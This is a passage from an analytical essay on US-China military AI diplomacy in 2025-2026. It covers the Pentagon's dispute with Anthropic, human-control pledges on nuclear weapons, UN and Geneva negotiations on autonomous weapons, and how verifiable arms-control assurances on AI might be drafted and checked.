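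None of the officials or documents mentioned here treats a rival's pledge as a reason to build less, even the one pledge that both Washington and Beijing accept, on human control over nuclear use. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that the two countries agreed on this principle while showing signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times. Neither breaks the pledge by doing this, since a human may still make the final decision with a machine's advice.

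### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also accept limits set by the companies that supply its technology. These might reassure a rival more than an internal rule would, because the government could not rewrite them alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest test so far of whether the United States will accept such limits.

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy that required models without such restrictions on lawful uses. In February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain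 risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported using Claude for intelligence and planning, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence. But he argued that today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

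Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful actions the armed forces could take. The argument is that a commander should not have to wonder in the middle of an operation whether a supplier approves, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a serious argument, and many people who distrust Hegseth would still not want a software company's terms of service to set military policy.

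OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the deadline. Under the wording OpenAI published, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept a written limit as long as the limit followed the government's own rules. But those rules are loose and the Pentagon can revise them, so such a clause adds little that a foreign government could rely on.

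Courts have divided over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

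The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are wise. A rival can learn more from the Pentagon's conduct than from the ruling. The Pentagon was prepared to lose a leading model rather than accept a restriction it said it had no plans to violate. It may have been defending the government's authority on principle, or it may have wanted to keep autonomous weapons available for later. China chose the second, more worrying interpretation. A question about this dispute prompted Jiang Bin's *Terminator* warning in March.

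## What the powers have agreed, and what they have refused to sign

As far as outsiders can tell, no agreement on military AI has made the United States, China or Russia cancel a planned weapon. Arms agreements sometimes have that effect. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon dropped a rifle-mounted laser at about the same time. The Chinese arms maker Norinco, which had been advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes, reportedly stopped making it around 2000.

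The powers' agreements on AI mostly cover how they will use weapons. None of them has accepted a cap on what it builds, and their joint statements about their aims are too vague for anyone to violate.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI but ruled out nothing specific. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, so other governments can hold Beijing to its own published statement.

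Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made modest claims for the statement. According to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried about the longer-term prospect of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything about either technology. He also distinguished the statement from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it puts them.

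The United States had already made human control of nuclear use its own policy in 2022, and nothing suggests that China had planned otherwise. A government that would never let a machine launch its missiles, whatever its rival did, gives up nothing by promising not to, and it doesn't need to trust its rival. In the worked example, restraint is the better choice for such a government at any value of p. The promise was therefore easy to agree on, but it could hardly change what either side built. It may still calm fears, because a government that believes its rival's promise has less reason to expect a war that no human ordered, and less reason to keep its own forces ready to launch at short notice.

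The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a Seoul summit text calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Seoul wording would apply to software used to inform a president whether missiles are on their way, but the Lima wording would not. A leader with ten minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on would still comply with the Lima statement. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since Seoul, he said he could not speak for Beijing.

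Another reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, then president-elect, would implement the agreement. "No, obviously not," Sullivan replied.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

The AI talks that Biden and Xi arranged took place once, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold such talks again, and they set a date at their Washington summit in September. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

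China's State Council published nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American ones. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text still said "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI, not only for systems far better than people.

China's Foreign Ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These are all confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misreading without limiting weapons. They can be worth having, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side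 would tell the other. It was also unclear whether the channel existed yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, that he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in front does not open its technology to the one behind. Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

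The leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. This is the closest the two governments have come to a joint pledge about their aims. But either government could accuse the other of disrespect at almost any time, and the accused could respond without changing its weapons programmes.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

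Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later described the agreement as meaning that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, both quote him.

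Bessent's sentences describe two different promises. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a drone may not attack even one truck unless a person had some part in choosing it. If the rule covers only "major" operations, that drone and a thousand others may attack without such involvement, provided that a general ordered the offensive. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which allows that completely autonomous systems may become necessary, would contradict the broad promise but not the narrow one. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also operate under the narrow promise.

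The Chinese readout is broader but makes a weaker commitment. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This covers civilian AI as well as weapons, but it is Xi's recommendation rather than a record of something both men accepted, and it contains no rule about military operations. Perhaps Bessent turned a general conversation into a specific agreement, or perhaps Beijing prefers not to publish a military commitment that others could quote against it. Both are plausible, and a Chinese officer could not learn from either version what his government promised.

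No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that in late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

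Keeping humans "involved" may not be much of a safeguard, as a recent American mistake shows. CNN reported in September that a chatbot used by US intelligence analysts had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Although humans took part at every stage, American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked again and discovered that the intelligence report had been written with AI's help. CCTV used the story to criticise the American rush into military AI, but it would be a fair warning to any army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

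Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He said the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead, and he called American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Beijing could therefore believe what Bessent said about human involvement and still expect the United States to build as fast as it could.

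The dialogue scheduled for November was supposed to go into more detail. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. Russia is not a party to any of these understandings, although Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen and met Trump and Xi together after their own talks.

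### Declarations on responsible use

The United States tried a wider approach before it turned to Beijing. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states undertake to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test them throughout their working lives and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force and does not limit the number or kind of weapons a state may build. Most of it resembles rules that the Pentagon already had, so Washington gave up very little. The first draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States left that out of the final version in November 2023.

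The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the text with the nuclear wording. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. They included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

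The A Coruña principles were modest. They affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training. They also asked states to share information about their oversight of such weapons, but only as far as national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but reluctant to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast. That comparison doesn't quite fit, since a state could sign all 20 principles and keep building such weapons. The Trump administration seems more likely to have objected to international AI governance as such. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally, and at the Shenzhen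 summit Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### How the powers voted at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they require governments to take a position. In December 2025 the Assembly voted on three that concern military AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons and five opposed it, according to *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The table lists the numbers for, against and abstaining in each vote, alongside the declarations.

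| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM text, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No invitation |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 (118–9–44) | Against | Did not vote against | Against |
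| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 (167–5–5) | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 (163 for, 5 against) | Against | Did not vote against | Against |

The United States promised human control of nuclear weapons in the Lima statement, but voted against the Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of them. Britain and France, which had made the same promise in 2022, also voted no. These votes don't contradict the promises, because the resolution is broader. It covers whole systems of command, control and communications, including the sensors that detect an attack and the links that carry orders, where armed forces already automate a good deal. It also presents human control as a stopgap until states eliminate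 nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers tend to dislike that kind of language. Still, the votes suggest where these governments want to keep their freedom to use AI.

The resolution on military AI in general was much less demanding, and set up informal exchanges in Geneva where states could share views. In 2024 the United States had voted for a similar resolution and for one on autonomous weapons, but a year later it opposed the new resolutions on both subjects. The president had changed in that year, while American technology had not changed enough to explain the reversal. A rival that had taken the 2024 votes as evidence of American intentions would have had to reassess those intentions.

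Russia opposed these resolutions under both American presidents. Its diplomats argue that discussion of autonomous weapons belongs in the expert group in Geneva, and that parallel talks in New York would only divide the work. China also prefers Geneva, which may explain its abstention in 2025.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group in Geneva works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their 2021 review conference sent the question of autonomous weapons back to the experts. In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. The next review conference opened on 16 November.

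Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, according to the Afghan agency Khaama Press. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) notes that Ukraine supported a protocol, or was at least open to one, even though it is fighting a war in which both sides are adding autonomy to their drones. Ukraine's position is relevant when a government argues that considering such rules is too dangerous for a country under threat.

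The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Governments will decide in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity.

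Journalists disagreed about who was to blame for the weak text. An early Associated Press report, published by CNA as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, attributed it to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A fuller version of the story, published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, said campaigners accused both countries but complained mainly of Russian obstruction. The German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) blamed Russia's resistance for the outcome and listed the United States and Israel among the countries that rejected binding rules.

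These accounts are consistent if one separates what each government wanted from how it behaved. All three states opposed a commitment to binding rules, but Russia also disrupted the conference. Its procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and stopped delegates from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing protocols. The United States negotiated over the terms. It asked for a five-year mandate and had to accept two years, according to heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Russia probably did the most to slow the talks, but they would not have produced a mandate for a treaty even without Russia.

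None of these accounts names China as an opponent, but that doesn't show that China was ready to sign. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can protect its reputation by staying quiet while others block it. China has said that it could support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, and it doesn't have to say whether conditions are ripe as long as the United States and Russia are opposed.

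### What a protocol would cost China

In April 2018, China surprised many delegates in Geneva by announcing that it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It soon became clear that China meant a ban on using them, not on developing or making them. Four years later, its working paper narrowed the ban to weapons with all five traits listed earlier, including being impossible to stop and killing indiscriminately.

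How much a protocol would restrict China depends on whose definition the negotiators adopt. France and Germany want to ban weapons that are entirely outside human command and regulate others with autonomous functions. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The table applies each approach to four imaginary weapons. Some entries are judgements, since the negotiators have not settled the wording.

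| Weapon | China's five traits | French and German approach | ICRC approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A munition that circles and attacks any radar matching a stored signal, and that its operator can recall | Allowed | Allowed under rules | Allowed under restrictions |
| A drone swarm that picks out soldiers by itself, and that its operator can recall | Allowed | Probably allowed under rules | Banned |
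| The same swarm, still attacking after jamming has cut its link | Outside the ban, but it fails China's test for acceptable weapons | Arguably banned | Banned |
| A weapon that nobody can stop, that kills anyone in its path and that learns beyond its makers' expectations | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under China's definition, a protocol would ban only the weapon in the last row, so China could sign without cancelling anything outsiders know it is building. The ICRC's definition would ban some of the drones that Chinese and American officers most want, if the officers intend to let those drones choose human targets. The French and German approach lies between the two, and most of its effect would come from the rules for permitted weapons, which China wants each country to write for itself.

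China's position on drone swarms whose communications have been jammed would be the best test of whether it means what it says about human control. A protocol could require every lethal drone to stop attacking when it loses contact with its operator, as China's own standard implies. That rule would remove much of the military value of autonomy for every country, including China, so offering it in Geneva would show other governments far more about Beijing's intentions than its support for a ban in principle has.

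The elements the experts agreed on in September do not go that far. They do not require weapons to be traceable, predictable or reliable, according to heise online, and they do not cover software that proposes targets for a human to approve, such as the Israeli army has used in Gaza. So a protocol based on them might also restrict the United States less than its opposition suggests.

### Whether existing law is enough

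The American case against a treaty begins with the existing laws of war, which already apply to autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon it uses, an army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The commander who launches a machine remains responsible for it. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that in 2021 the American delegation argued for a non-binding text, saying it would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. American officials have added that the weapons' greater precision may spare civilians. Some also worry that a broad definition could cover useful defences, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, while less scrupulous countries ignored the treaty.

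This position is reasonable, since a vague treaty could well be worse than a clear manual, but it assumes that commanders can apply existing law to these weapons. The ICRC replies that this is hard when nobody can predict or limit what a weapon will do. An officer who doesn't know which target a machine will strike, or when, cannot easily judge beforehand whether the harm to civilians will be excessive. According to Anews, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments themselves and fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain these weapons unless states prohibit them.

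The protocol on blinding lasers also counts against the American case. The laws of war already applied to lasers in 1995, yet governments still thought it useful to ban blinding lasers by name. American officials could answer that blinding lasers had few military uses, whereas autonomy may affect nearly every weapon an army has. That is true, and it weakens the comparison. But they would also be admitting that they object to losing something valuable, which is a different argument from saying that the law is already sufficient.

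The laws of war protect civilians and limit suffering, but they were never meant to reassure one great power about another. A swarm of drones could distinguish perfectly between soldiers and civilians and still be able to destroy a neighbour's air force in an afternoon. The neighbour would have good reason to build its own swarm, even if the first one was lawful. Most of the proposed treaties could likewise save many lives without doing much to slow a military competition.

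### Why the powers agree on use and not on capability

The Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding and China's proposed ban all concern how weapons are used, so each government can keep its weapons and its own interpretation of what it promised. None requires inspections or would oblige armed forces to give up equipment. Such pledges also address dangers that both sides share, such as a nuclear launch by mistake, so neither government loses if its rival benefits too.

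A cap on capability would require the United States and China to settle which of them is ahead. If they froze military AI at its present level, China would be fixed in second place, which it has no reason to accept. If they agreed to equal levels, the United States would give up a lead that Trump values so highly that he won't even share information about it. The naval powers got around the same difficulty in 1922 by agreeing on a ratio of 5 to 3 for battleships, which they could count. Nobody has found a comparable unit for targeting software. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but limiting it would involve the commercial companies that own most of it. Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

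Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He has suggested that the United States and China instead discuss limiting capability through a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). A threshold would avoid the quarrel over ratios, since neither country would have crossed it yet. But a government that expects to cross it first has the least reason to agree, and both would need a way to tell whether the other had stopped.

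For now, the only limits on capability are those each country imposes on the other. The United States does not let China buy chips more advanced than Nvidia's H200. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that at the end of November China announced export controls on certain walking robots, their main components and their software, which take effect on 29 December. Restrictions like these may slow a rival's programme more than any promise has, but they also lead the rival to conclude that it must learn to make everything at home. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where AI regulation is on the agenda along with trade and Taiwan.

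## How to write an assurance that a rival could rely on

If Trump and Xi wanted to exchange assurances in Miami that changed what their armed forces build, each would have to make a promise that the other could see being broken in time to respond. They have not yet made such a promise. Writing one takes five steps.

### The drafting steps

The drafter starts by naming an act that the state will give up and that others could photograph and date. Destroying a satellite with a missile is such an act, which is why the American moratorium on such tests needed so little trust. A promise not to seek an advantage gives a rival nothing comparable to observe. If a state's own officers can't tell from a promise what they must stop doing, a foreign government can't tell either.

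Both sides also have to count the same things. In the 1970s, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. American and Soviet negotiators therefore agreed in the SALT II treaty of 1979 that if either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides largely observed it for years. A similar rule would suit drones, whose software is just as hard to see. Once a side had tested a type of drone attacking without an operator, it would count every drone of that type, whatever software the drone was running.

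An assurance also needs carefully defined terms. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. They decided to write parallel glossaries so that each team could see exactly what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

The drafter then says how the other side will check. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. They needed inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty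 they signed that year left out underground tests. Drafters who can't agree on access can likewise limit the promise to what outsiders can see.

The promise should also state what follows a breach. Otherwise, a government that finds 510 drones where it expected 500 must either overlook the extra ten or abandon the agreement. A response in kind is usually the most believable penalty, since the injured state can carry it out alone. For example, it might be allowed to add as many drones as its rival had hidden if the rival doesn't explain or remove them within a month.

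The first exchange of assurances should be small enough that a state could recover if its rival cheated. It might cover a single type of weapon, or last only two years.

### What early warning does to the trust threshold

In the worked example, a state that held back while its rival built lost 10, so it had to be 87.5 percent sure of its rival before restraint made sense. A costly signal from Beijing raised Washington's estimate only to 0.857. Now suppose that Washington would learn of a Chinese build-up early enough to start building too, and that this cuts the loss from 10 to 5. Restraint is at least as good as building when

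−5(1−p) ≥ −p − 3(1−p)

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 0.667. The estimate of 0.857 clears this threshold comfortably, even though Washington has learned nothing more about what Beijing wants.

The warning doesn't have to be perfect. If it came in time, Washington would build too and lose 3, as in any arms race; otherwise Washington would lose the full 10. A system that worked five times out of seven would bring the average loss to 5.

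A warmer promise would have to be strong evidence of peaceful aims to match the effect of early warning. If Washington put the probability that China is peaceful at 0.6 and had no early warning, it would need a signal that peaceful governments were nearly five times as likely to send as aggressive ones. With early warning, a ratio of four to three is enough. If the loss fell to 4.5, the threshold would be 0.6 and Washington could hold back without any signal. Early warning also remains useful if a new Chinese leader has different aims, whereas evidence about the old leader's motives does not.

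Warning might restrain an ambitious rival too. In the example, the dominance-seeking state gains 2 only if it builds and the other side doesn't. If the other side caught it five times out of seven and built in reply, cheating would yield about −1.6 on average, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. This assumes that the cheat could not gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

False alarms can make a warning system worse than none. Suppose Washington acts on every alarm, and a false one starts an arms race that counts as a loss of 3. If a rival that kept its word had a one-in-ten chance of triggering an alarm, Washington's threshold would be 0.74. At one in four, it would be 0.89, higher than with no warning system. Beijing has a threshold too, so each side needs warning about the other.

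Small steps help in a different way. They lower the threshold if the loss from being cheated shrinks by a larger proportion than the other losses, as it probably would if the weapons concerned were too few to let the cheat coerce anyone. Dividing every payoff by ten would leave the threshold at 0.875, but if the losses were 0.1 from building needlessly, 0.3 from an arms race and 0.4 from being cheated, the threshold would be 0.5. Such a small step would reveal little about motives, as Montgomery argued, but it would give the two sides practice in checking on each other.

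### What outsiders can check

Large platforms are the easiest to monitor, because satellites can photograph a warship, a runway or a drone the size of a fighter. Small drones are much harder, because an army can keep hundreds of them in a few shipping containers. Inspectors would have to visit depots, or each side could watch the other's exercises, since an army that plans to fight with a swarm of a thousand drones has to practise with a swarm that size. Either kind of access would also show a rival where the drones are and how ready their crews are.

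States accepted inspections on their territory only late in the Cold War. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the superpowers checked compliance with earlier treaties almost entirely through their own intelligence. The first major treaty to rely on intrusive inspection was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of ground-launched missiles.

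Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements is about large computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into monitoring chips at known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

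Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. Satellites can reliably detect computing sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, usually by their cooling equipment. A smaller site can look like any other building. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and used public sources, located the buildings housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But an army can train a drone's targeting software on far fewer than 10,000 chips, so a limit on the largest models would be much easier to check than a limit on the software that most worries front-line commanders.

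*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks for work that uses thousands of chips for months. The table lists these layers, with whistleblowers and interviews combined, alongside other methods. The third column is partly inference, because nobody has tried most of these methods on a rival.

| Method | What it can detect | What it would show a rival | How ready it is |
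|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Ships, airfields, large drones, big computing sites | Little that the rival can't already see | In use |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new AI chips go | The size and location of a state's computing capacity | Technically feasible, but no international system exists |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip has been running | Models and code, if the safeguards fail | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a state |
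| Taps on the links between chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Models and code, if the safeguards fail | Needs new devices and computers that both sides trust |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that the operator left out of its declaration | When a site is busy | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false declarations | Potentially anything the employee knows | Ready soonest, but of uncertain effect |
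| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Nothing volunteered, though an accuser may expose its sources | In use, but hard for others to confirm |
| Monitoring hardware inside weapons | Whether a weapon runs the agreed software | Possibly how the weapon behaves and how to defeat it | Early research |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could evade the devices in and around chips until research advances. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that many agreements could probably be verified even if states needed them very soon, provided those states had the political will and the monitored countries took some part. If inspectors can't tell what a site is running, its owner can already switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This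 method is crude, and few governments would accept it for a site that also serves their economy.

A human-approval step is the hardest thing to verify, because an army can change the setting after the inspectors leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers monitoring the chips inside drones, but acknowledges that the owner could end the monitoring and break its promise at any time. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond to a breach in kind. It is still unclear how to translate promises about weapons into rules that hardware can check.

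Even an honest record of approvals would prove little about human control. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The person pressing it may lack the time or the information to challenge the machine's proposed target. Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. If each drone proposed one target within ten minutes, that soldier would have about three seconds for each decision.

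A state could instead promise a minimum time for each decision, or a maximum number of drones per operator. Inspectors at an exercise could check the drone limit by counting drones and operators, although the army might behave differently in war. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the same hearing, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. The records needed for an audit would help inspectors, but they might also teach a rival how to fool the system.

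### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, suggested more specific promises in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times reported that month that neither government had publicly endorsed their ideas.

Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might not know whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang wants explicit red lines that forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

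These proposals name specific acts, which makes them better than a promise to respect each other or to keep AI under human control. Defining the protected systems would be harder. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. A government that listed everything it wanted protected would give its rival a list of targets, but without any list, an attacker could hit a protected system without knowing it.

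Checking whether a human started an attack would be harder still, because a victim that found an intruder in its network would have no good way to tell. A promise to stay out of nuclear command systems altogether would be easier to check, because any intrusion traced to the other side would break it. It would also be a bigger sacrifice, since military planners and intelligence agencies might have to give up access they value.

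Jiang also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise want governments to specify how much human control they require and which uses of AI in nuclear systems they rule out.

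The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions in command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. A rival could hardly inspect a firebreak but might not need to, because the other government has its own reasons to want one that works.

### Hotlines and their Cold War precedents

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Trump and Xi have since agreed to create a channel for incidents, though not specifically a military one.

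Lonergan argues that such a hotline is a confidence-building measure, not arms control, because it would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. In the worked example, it would not change the trust threshold, because a hotline limits the damage from an accident but gives no warning of a secret build-up.

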